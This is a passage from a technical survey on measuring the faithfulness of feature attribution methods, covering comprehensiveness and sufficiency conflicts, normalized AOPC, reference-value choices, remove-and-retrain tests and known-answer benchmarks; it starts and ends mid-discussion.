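The distinction matters for reading published comparisons. Samek and colleagues tested heatmaps on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which some of them had helped develop, had the highest AOPC on all three. Gradient maps did worst, and on one dataset they did worse than a random ordering, which the researchers suspected was because the classifier had been trained on different images. They also said that gradients address "a slightly different problem". *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem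 in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise found that plain gradients gave features with linear effects a relevance close to one, which correctly describes the model's sensitivity but not each feature's effect on the prediction.

Even metrics with the same name can be calculated differently. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, computes sufficiency by restoring features one after another and summarizing the results as an area, instead of keeping one fixed set of features. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of the probability and averages over the top one to five tokens for short texts, or the top 1% to 5% for long ones.

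Measuring the fall in log-probability instead of probability can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose a model starts at a probability of 0.8. Removing the top word lowers it to 0.4 under the first explanation and 0.6 under the second, and removing the top two words lowers it to 0.2 and 0.05. The first explanation has the larger average fall in probability (0.5 against 0.475), but the second has the larger average fall in log-probability (1.53 against 1.04), because the logarithm gives more weight to the drop to 0.05.

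### One named feature on OR and AND

Nothing in the two-feature model makes comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict, because each feature adds its share whether or not the other is present. The two measures can conflict in two small logical models. The model "x₁ OR x₂" scores 1 if at least one feature is 1, and "x₁ AND x₂" scores 1 only if both are. Both models score 1 on the input (1, 1). Suppose an explanation names only x₁, and removing a feature means setting it to zero.

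| | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Score with x₁ removed | 1 | 0 |
| Score with only x₁ kept | 1 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0 | 1 |

The explanation has perfect sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness for OR, and the reverse for AND. This is because x₁ is enough for OR but not needed, while it is needed for AND but not enough. Naming both features would give perfect scores on both models, but naming every feature does so for any model, so a useful comparison has to be between explanations that name the same number of features.

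The Shapley value is (½, ½) for both models. In the OR model, whichever feature enters first raises the score, and in the AND model, whichever enters second does. Someone who sees only (½, ½) therefore cannot tell whether one feature is enough or both are needed.

Metrics that compare attributions with score changes have a related problem. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Normalized AOPC* that for an OR model, the attributions would have to be 0 and 0 to match the single deletions, yet add up to 1 to match the deletion of both features. No vector can do both. If the three deletions are equally likely, the best compromise is (⅓, ⅓), with an infidelity of 1/9. Even the best possible attribution can therefore score poorly, because a single number per feature cannot describe the interaction.

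Rankings by comprehensiveness and sufficiency also conflict on real text. In DeYoung and colleagues' results for film reviews, the gradient scored better than attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097).

### The case for letting the use decide

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are unavoidable and that the purpose of an explanation should determine which metric to use. Their argument begins with a common formula for the metrics:

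$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here e is the explanation, ν is the set of comparisons to make between the input and altered versions of it, ℓ is an assessment of how the model's score responds in each comparison, and 𝒜 is the rule for combining the assessments. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form and proved that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does:

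| Metric | Comparison with the original input | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | minus the squared prediction error | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random subsets of one size replaced | fall in score, paired with summed attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | fall in score | single value |
| AOPC | top features removed step by step | fall in score | mean |
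| PGI | noise added to the top features | size of the change in score | mean |
| Sufficiency | only the named features kept | minus the fall in score | single value |
| Insertion | top features restored step by step | score | area |
| PGU | noise added to the other features | minus the size of the change in score | mean |

PGI and PGU stand for the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features. Both measure how far the score moves, whether up or down. If the noise has the same spread for every feature, the gradient does better on PGI in the two-feature model, because noise in x₂ moves the score three times as far as noise in x₁.

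The formula covers metrics that test a fixed model by changing its input, but not methods that retrain the model without certain features. For the metrics it covers, the argument's first premise is a mathematical result and is hard to dispute.

The next premise is that an attribution does not by itself determine which claim is being made. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and accuracy requires a definite statement to check. A set of words could mean "the model needed these" or "these were enough". A vector could be a set of predictions, a ranking or a way to select a few features. The premise is supported by the fact that (½, ½) describes both OR and AND, and by the reversal between the gradient and the contributions. But a software developer could settle the claim in advance by defining what the numbers mean, as is done for a contribution. The premise is therefore more convincing for a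 heatmap alone than for an attribution that comes with a definition and a reference value.

Shanklin and colleagues then argue that the metrics differ mainly in the claims they test. All of them share one standard of accuracy, which is how the model's score responds to changes in the input. They disagree about which changes matter and what response the explanation should lead us to expect. An appendix gives an example with four binary features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three attributions each win on a different metric:

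| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency of the top two (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness of the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1 out of 20, because they do little without the others.

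They conclude from these premises that several metrics are legitimate, and that choosing one means asking which claim the explanation's users need to rely on. This conclusion needs one more assumption, because the common formula shows where the choices lie but does not exclude bad metrics. For example, reversing the sign of comprehensiveness would produce a metric that rewards explanations for naming irrelevant words, yet still satisfies their formal conditions. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are legitimate because people have reasons, which the formula does not supply, to want to know what a model needed and what was enough for it.

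### The reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues look for those reasons in US credit law. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

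The case study uses a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses the Shapley rule to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, this selection is equivalent to maximizing a variant of faithfulness correlation, so anyone who uses the procedure is implicitly choosing that metric.

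They examine two parts of that choice. One is the reference profile. They argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. One of the regulators' examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

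The other part is how to treat factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley rule gives the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the stated reasons. If that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

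Other metrics would select other reasons:

| Two stated reasons | Selected by | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | Shapley shares; sufficiency | 5.5 |
| Short history, high credit use | effect of correcting each factor alone | 4 |
| Missed payments, high credit use | comprehensiveness | 7 |

(Short history could replace high credit use in the last row, because removing either one removes the whole joint effect.)

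Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has two flaws, despite its appeal for an applicant. It names two factors that share a single effect, and it fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, as in the OR model. Correcting one factor then leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore propose no replacement for the Shapley rule. They conclude that the lender would have to justify dividing joint effects, since the notice should also direct applicants to consequential problems.

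How an explanation will be used is therefore a good basis for choosing the reference, but it does not settle how to treat interactions. This weakens the advice to let the use decide, since one use can have several purposes that favour different metrics. It also leaves room for self-interest. Shanklin and colleagues cite research warning that ambiguity lets companies choose explanations that are hard to contest. A lender that fixed its metric before seeing the results would have less opportunity to do this.

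### Different claims or bad measurements?

A rival view is that faithfulness is a single property that some metrics measure badly. Metrics that define different quantities can still measure the same property, some worse than others. For example, the height of a mercury column and the electrical resistance of a wire can both be used to measure temperature, and one thermometer can be worse than another. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't refute the rival view when they quote a 2025 study that found some metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" and reply that the metrics define different quantities, so they cannot be noisy measurements of the same one.

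A better way to tell the two views apart is to specify what an attribution claims and check whether the metrics still disagree. For the gradient and the contributions, infidelity and correlation agree about which vector is better once the numbers are defined as either effects per unit or effects of removal. AOPC is a harder case because it can give different scores to two attributions that are both correct.

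Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four features, all equal to 1. The features contribute (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) in the first model and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the second, so both models output 1. Removing the first model's features one by one, from largest contribution to smallest, produces cumulative drops in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. The attributions are exactly right in both cases, and the second average is higher only because that model relies mainly on one feature, so its output falls sooner.

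Interactions can make the problem worse. Edin and colleagues also compared 0.7·(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3·(x₃ OR x₄) with the same model with AND in place of OR. They tried every order of removal and found that AOPC lies between 0.325 and 0.6 for the OR model, and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the AND model. The worst ranking for the AND model therefore has a higher AOPC than the best ranking for the OR model.

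Their remedy, normalized AOPC, rescales each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for the same model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}$$

One equation in the paper mistakenly subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the lowest. Subtracting the lowest value gives (0.75 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50) for the first linear model and (0.90 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) for the second, so both correct attributions score 1.

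The limits also vary between real models. Edin and colleagues tested language models on text classification. For short Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but mediocre for the second. DeYoung and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem by reporting the scores of random rankings for comparison. The average sufficiency of random rankings was 0.081 on one dataset and 0.487 on another.

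Normalizing changed the order of the models more than the order of the attribution methods. On the news dataset AG-News, the rank correlation between the original and normalized comprehensiveness scores was only 0.25 across models, but 0.90 across attribution methods. For a single model and input, normalization is a linear rescaling, so it can change the order of the methods only when scores are averaged over inputs with different limits. The one exception was sufficiency on the inference dataset SNLI, where the order of the methods changed slightly and the order of the models did not change.

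Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared AOPC across models, and argue that those studies' conclusions may need re-evaluation. The issue still arises in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects the faithfulness of its explanations. Removing layers produces a different model, whose scores may have different limits, so a change in the raw scores would not by itself show that the explanations had become more or less faithful.

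The main drawback is computing time. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues used beam search, which builds up an order one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders. The search took about ten minutes per 512-token text on a high-end graphics processor. Keeping five partial orders was enough for most datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000.

These results support the rival view in one respect. Raw AOPC is a bad measure for comparing models on how correctly an attribution ranks their features, and the fact that attributions have different uses does not justify it. But correcting the measure does not remove the conflict between claims. In the AND model above, the ranking with the best comprehensiveness must start with one feature from each pair, because that breaks both pairs as early as possible. The ranking with the best sufficiency must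 put x₁ and x₂ in the top two places, because that keeps the more valuable pair intact for as long as possible. No ranking can do both, so no attribution can score perfectly on both metrics, even after normalization.

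## Removing a feature: reference values, unnatural inputs and retraining

Comprehensiveness, deletion and most other faithfulness metrics assume that a feature mattered if removing it lowers the model's score. But most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value, and the drop in score depends on the replacement. The altered input may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with half its pixels blacked out. The score may then fall because the photograph is strange, even if the missing pixels held no evidence.

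### A different reference, a different ranking

The two-feature model x₁ + 3·x₂ illustrates the first problem. At the input (4, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the contributions are (4, 3). Suppose the analyst instead uses a reference of (3.5, 0), perhaps because 3.5 is the average value of x₁. Replacing x₁ now lowers the score only from 7 to 6.5, while replacing x₂ still lowers it to 4. The contributions become (0.5, 3), so x₂ now ranks above x₁.

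| | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (3.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | (4, 3) | (0.5, 3) |
| Deletion area, x₁ removed first (lower is better) | 3.25 | 5.875 |
| Deletion area, x₂ removed first (lower is better) | 3.75 | 4.625 |

The gradient, (1, 3), ranks x₂ first. On the deletion metric, it therefore scores worse than the attribution (4, 3) when the reference is zero and better when the other reference is used, although the model and both attributions are the same. Neither reference is wrong, since (4, 3) correctly describes how the input differs from zero and (0.5, 3) how it differs from the other reference. It would be a mistake, however, to test an attribution computed against zero by replacing features with 3.5.

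*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) examined this dependence for linear models in general. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the best deletion order ranks features by weight times input. Four methods produce that order: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (which replaces one feature at a time) and RISE (which averages the score over random masks that leave the feature visible).

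The paper's second result is that when a feature is removed by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it, instead of overwriting it, the best order depends only on the weights. The paper concludes that the plain gradient becomes optimal, but its proof has the direction reversed. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to x₁ raises the expected score by 0.5 and adding it to x₂ raises it by 1.5. Under deletion a lower score is better, so x₁ should be removed first, which is the opposite of the gradient's ranking. The broader point still holds, because an order based only on the weights will often differ from one based on weight times input.

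### Eleven references on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They used 11 references of four kinds: added noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, local changes such as shuffling nearby pixels, and changes that keep only some of the image's frequencies. The methods' ranking by deletion varied widely with the reference, so anyone who chose the reference after seeing the results could favour a particular method.

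The ranking by insertion was much steadier. However, insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so its early images are the least natural. Picard and colleagues measured how unnatural an image is by its distance, in the network's internal representation, from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score came from fairly natural images. The steady insertion ranking may therefore reflect how quickly each method's top pixels make the image resemble the training images again. The insertion ranking was also less steady on a second type of network, a vision transformer.

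Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score does not stop the rankings from changing with the reference. Earlier researchers had proposed this remedy and found it fairly stable with the references they tried, but the rankings changed again when Picard and colleagues used references that remove more information.

### The trade-off between removing information and staying natural

A good replacement should erase the evidence in a region while leaving an image that the network can process normally. Picard and colleagues measured how much each replacement reduced the network's raw class scores and how far it moved the image from the training distribution. Among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also moved the image further from that distribution, while gentler ones often left the object recognizable.

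A plain patch, such as a grey rectangle, can also count as evidence for some class, even though it looks blank to a person. When the researchers replaced whole images with references, the network still confidently predicted a class for most of the references.

Generative models can fill a gap with realistic content, but this may put back the evidence the test is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If a faithful attribution ranks the snow first, the generative model replaces it with more snow and the prediction barely changes. If an unfaithful attribution ranks the dog first, the generative model may replace the dog with snow and strengthen the prediction. In both cases the metric would misjudge the attribution.

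Their own solution is to search, separately for each network, for an image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer close to zero, and to use its pixels as replacements. This gave a better trade-off than the standard references. Part of the advantage comes from their choice of measure, because they measured the removal of information by raw class scores and designed the image to leave those scores with almost no input. The search may also fail to find the best image, as they acknowledge. Since every network needs its own image, comparing two networks would also mean comparing two different replacements.

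### Retraining on the altered inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took a different approach: they left the altered images strange and trained new networks to expect them. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
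2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the attribution method is supposed to be, because the method found the pixels that carried the information. A random ranking and a simple edge detector serve as controls, since neither uses a network.

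The random ranking alone shows how much the unfamiliarity of altered images can matter. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after 90% of the pixels were removed at random. A second ResNet-50, trained on such images, reached 63.5%. Missing information therefore cannot explain most of the first network's loss of accuracy, because the altered images still contained enough for the second to classify most of them correctly.

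Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

The main experiment covered 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal, and no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, also did worse than random. Two related methods did far better. One squares the noisy estimates before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Squaring the basic attributions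 without averaging moved them from below random to slightly above it.

These results take a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five levels, with three runs each, and left out ImageNet because of the computing required.

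### Information in the data or evidence in the model?

Retraining deals with unfamiliar inputs by changing the model, but the attribution is meant to explain the original model. Suppose two features are always equal and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first feature above the second. When ROAR removes the first feature and retrains, the new model learns to use the second and accuracy does not fall, so the correct attribution gets a bad score.

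Hooker and colleagues recognized that retraining changes the model and that redundant features are a problem. They recommended testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone. That drop would show that the features together carried the information, but not which copy the original model had used. Redundancy is normal in photographs because neighbouring pixels are similar, as the 63.5% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels suggests.

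ROAR can also make the reverse error. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution with no information about the model can score better than one that has it. Their example uses two independent coin flips, x₁ and x₂, and a label that equals x₁. If a badly trained model uses only x₂, a faithful attribution selects x₂. Removing x₂ leaves x₁, from which a new model can predict the label perfectly, so the faithful attribution gets the worst possible ROAR result. A rule that selects x₁ for every model gets the best possible result, because without x₁ the new model can only guess the label.

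ROAR is also sensitive to the shape of the removed region. Song and colleagues removed random parts of photographs of 200 bird species. With 90% of each image removed, retrained networks reached 62.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 5.3% when they formed a single rectangle. The removal was random in both cases, so the gap doesn't reflect the quality of any explanation. Removing scattered pixels leaves traces of the whole bird, while removing a large rectangle can hide it completely.

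This favours attribution methods with smooth, blob-like maps. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several methods, a step that uses no information about the model. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It had the same effect in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to reduce such side effects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of the two best methods.

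As Song and colleagues point out, processing a map without access to the model cannot add information about the model. But a blurred map may still be a better ranking, because averaging can cancel noise and make existing information easier to use. The blurring results alone therefore do not show that ROAR is wrong. The comparison between scattered pixels and a rectangle is stronger evidence, since neither ranking contained any information to recover. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report how smooth the maps are alongside the scores, but they do not recommend abandoning ROAR.

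### How negative attributions reveal the label

ROAR's most surprising result was that established methods did worse than random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces much of this to features with negative attributions. These features count against the predicted class, so a test that removes the highest values first leaves them in place. A new network can still learn a lot about the label from a feature that counts strongly against a class.

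For example, suppose a dataset of handwritten digits has 100 images of each digit, and a certain vertical stroke appears in 90 of the ones, 30 of the sevens and no other digit. The original network uses the stroke as evidence for a one, so the stroke gets a high positive attribution in images of ones and a negative attribution in images of sevens. Removing the highest-ranked pixels then erases the stroke from the ones but leaves it in the sevens.

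| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ones with the stroke | 90 | 0 |
| Sevens with the stroke | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that an image with the stroke is a seven | 25% | 100% |

A network trained on the altered images can learn that the stroke always means seven, a clue that the removal created. In the original data, the stroke suggested the opposite. The mutual information between the stroke and whether an image is a seven rises from about 0.02 to 0.11 bits. Cai and colleagues give a general argument that shared features become more informative in this way.

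A feature that raises the raw score of the correct class can still get a negative attribution if the attribution explains the probability instead of the raw score. Suppose that without a certain feature, the raw scores for seven and one are 2 and 0, so the probability of a seven is 88%. If the feature adds 1 to the score for seven and 3 to the score for one, both scores become 3 and the probability of a seven drops to 50%. Negative values on the object itself therefore don't necessarily mean the attribution is wrong.

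Ranking the pixels by the absolute value of their attributions is one way to test this diagnosis. In Cai and colleagues' illustrative example, removing pixels in this order left retrained accuracy 6% below that of random removal, whereas removing them by signed value had left it above. Their explanation also fits Hooker and colleagues' observation that squaring the attributions, which removes the signs, was enough to beat the random ranking. Ignoring signs does not help with redundant features, however, because a copy of a feature that the original model never used still gets a low attribution and stays in the image.

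### Keeping the top features

Cai and colleagues therefore prefer the reverse procedure, keep-and-retrain, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels and trains a new network on the rest. Higher accuracy then indicates a better attribution. To score well, an attribution no longer has to find every informative feature, as long as it ranks informative ones at the top.

They also propose faster versions that adjust the original network instead of training a new one. The fastest keeps the hidden layers fixed and retrains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. It uses a tenth of the training images for a tenth of the time, so it runs about 100 times as fast as keep-and-retrain. It also stays closer to the original network, because the hidden layers cannot learn to use new evidence.

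*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the longer version of the paper, lists the percentage accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 and STL10 contain small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Test and dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better): MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
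| ROAR: CIFAR10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| ROAR: STL10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep and retrain (higher is better): MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Keep and retrain: CIFAR10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Keep and retrain: STL10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| Keep, retrain last layer (higher is better): MNIST | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| Keep, retrain last layer: CIFAR10 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
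| Keep, retrain last layer: STL10 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

Every method does worse than random on ROAR, and integrated gradients is the worst on MNIST. On the tests that keep the top pixels, integrated gradients comes first on all three datasets, although its lead on CIFAR10 with full retraining is smaller than the variation between runs.

Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and found that this barely distinguished the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed attributions with squared ones, which made ROAR look better at telling methods apart than it would have with signed attributions alone.

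The table also shows a weakness of keep-and-retrain, which can score an attribution below the same attribution with every sign reversed. When ROAR removes the top 90% of pixels, it leaves the bottom 10%, which are the pixels keep-and-retrain would keep if the signs were reversed. The ROAR rows are therefore also keep-and-retrain scores for the reversed attributions. For SmoothGrad on STL10, the reversed version scores 65.9 and the original 62.7, a gap about ten times the variation between runs. The likely reason is that a strongly negative gradient also marks a pixel that matters to the network, since darkening that pixel would raise the network's score. For integrated gradients on the same dataset, the original scores clearly higher, at 72.0 against 60.7.

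The choice of reference also helps integrated gradients. Cai and colleagues replaced pixels with the same value that integrated gradients uses as its reference. They argue that an attribution makes sense only relative to its reference, as the two-feature example illustrates. But the gradient and SmoothGrad have no reference, so the test suits integrated gradients better. And because integrated gradients with a black reference gives black pixels zero attribution, its top pixels on MNIST lie on the digit whatever the network has learned.

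The standard for judging the tests is also partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients would beat SmoothGrad and that SmoothGrad would beat the plain gradient. They then treated agreement with that order as evidence for their tests. Checking the tests on models whose correct attributions are known would be more convincing.

Retraining only the last layer keeps the test close to the original model, but it also brings back some of that model's difficulty with unnatural inputs. Random removal leaves the same information in the MNIST images under every test, yet accuracy is 78.6% with full retraining and 32.9% with only the last layer retrained. Much of that gap is probably because the fixed layers cannot handle images with so few pixels, though the lighter training may contribute.

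On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues again retrained only the last layer. They measured the gap in accuracy between removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first, where a larger gap is better.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
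| SwinT | −5.0 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

On SwinT, a transformer network, integrated gradients did barely better than a random ranking, which shows that the test can contradict its designers' expectations. They suggest that the gradient may be nearly flat along most of the route from the reference to the image, or that the effects of interacting features may cancel. Their example of cancellation is (x₁ − x₂)², where integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives both features zero at (1, 1).

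Cai and colleagues argue that averaging over several routes would reduce the cancellation, and that this is why adding noise helped, but their example does not support the argument. If x₁ changes first, it gets +1 and x₂ gets −1. If x₂ changes first, the values swap. Averaging the two routes, as the Shapley rule does, gives both features zero again. Noise clearly improved the result on SwinT, but the reason is still unknown.

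### Removing words from a language model's input

The same problems arise with text. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "film" and "good" leaves a fragment that few writers would produce. A tester can also replace a word with a mask symbol or set its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) to zero. Each choice gives the model a different input. Retraining a large language model for every attribution method is rarely practical.

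An alternative to deleting a fixed set of words is to remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on their attributions. Zhao and Shan, who proposed this approach, scale each attribution to a number sᵢ between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, they keep word i's embedding with probability sᵢ and set it to zero otherwise. To test comprehensiveness, they zero it with probability sᵢ. They then measure the distance Δ between the model's probabilities for the next word before and after the change. With Δ₀ as the distance when every embedding is zero, the two scores are:

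$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher is better for both, unlike the ordinary sufficiency score.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the sᵢ, so a method that gives every word a high sᵢ keeps more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random attributions kept about 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept about 20. Because they left the model more text, the random attributions got a better soft sufficiency score (0.132) than the four methods (between 0.086 and 0.089).

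Huang and Chan's remedy is to compare methods at the same expected share of kept words, π. They raise every sᵢ to a power α, which they choose so that the average equals π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the values 0.81 and 0.09 keep an average of 0.9 words out of two. With α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which keep an average of 1.2 words. This changes the amount of text kept but not the ranking. Repeating the test for π between 0.05 and 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the result.

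With this control, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models in the study, as they should, but they still beat some established methods on comprehensiveness on both models. Most methods beat random attributions only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan cannot say whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods misplace the most important words. A third possibility is that a text with most of its embeddings set to zero is too unnatural for the model to respond normally. Huang and Chan acknowledge as a limitation that controlling the amount of text does not make the altered text natural.

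The study also introduces an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them its lead depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions and one of the five datasets averaged. Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 on BoolQ, while scores on the other datasets were all below 1. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, behind raw attention weights and a method called Value Zeroing, at 0.57 each. Huang and Chan also tried several values for the number of model layers Grad-ELLM combines and kept the one that did best on these same metrics, an advantage the competing methods did not have.

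## Testing the metrics on models whose workings are known

When random attributions beat established methods on comprehensiveness, either the methods or the metric could be at fault, and researchers can't tell which by testing on an ordinary model. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth call this a "chicken and egg problem" because researchers need explanations to learn how a model works, but they need to know how it works to evaluate the explanations.

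One way to test a metric is a known-answer test, in which the tester builds a model or dataset so that the correct attribution is known in advance. The tester then uses the metric to score the correct attribution alongside some wrong ones and checks whether the correct one scores best.

Testing a metric on a model whose workings are known measures the metric's validity, which is whether its scores track the right answer. Reliability is whether the metric ranks methods consistently from one input to the next. A metric that always gave the best score to the smoothest heatmap could be very reliable without being valid. A metric can also be right on average and still be unreliable. Suppose method A is better than method B on every image, but noise in the metric makes A score higher on only 60% of them. A comparison on one image would be right 60% of the time, while a majority vote over 100 independent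 images would be right about 97% of the time.

### How much the tester really knows

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the example of a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumor also has a small cross at the bottom. The cross predicts the label, but a classifier trained on these images may have learned to recognize tumors instead of the cross. A heatmap that highlighted the cross would then be wrong, even though a tester might treat the cross as the correct answer.

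Adding the cross to healthy scans would give better evidence. If the classifier starts reporting tumors, it must be using the cross. It may still use the tumor as well, so the experiment shows that the cross should receive some of the attribution but not how much.

The tester knows what a hand-built network does because someone chose every weight. But the rule it computes does not always determine the correct attribution. For x₁ AND x₂, neither feature alone makes the output true, so the tester still has to decide how to divide the credit between them.

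### Unit tests for attribution methods

XAI-Units, a benchmark from Lee and colleagues, pairs hand-built networks with artificial data. The simplest network computes a weighted sum. In another, a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of a numerical one, just as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In a third, a yes-or-no feature changes another feature's weight. Others compute AND and OR, or treat zero as a meaningful value, as it is for heart rate.

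Lee and colleagues ran common attribution methods on 1,000 test inputs per dataset and measured the mean squared error against an answer key. These are some of the results for the hand-built networks, where lower is better:

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Switch | Meaningful zero | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
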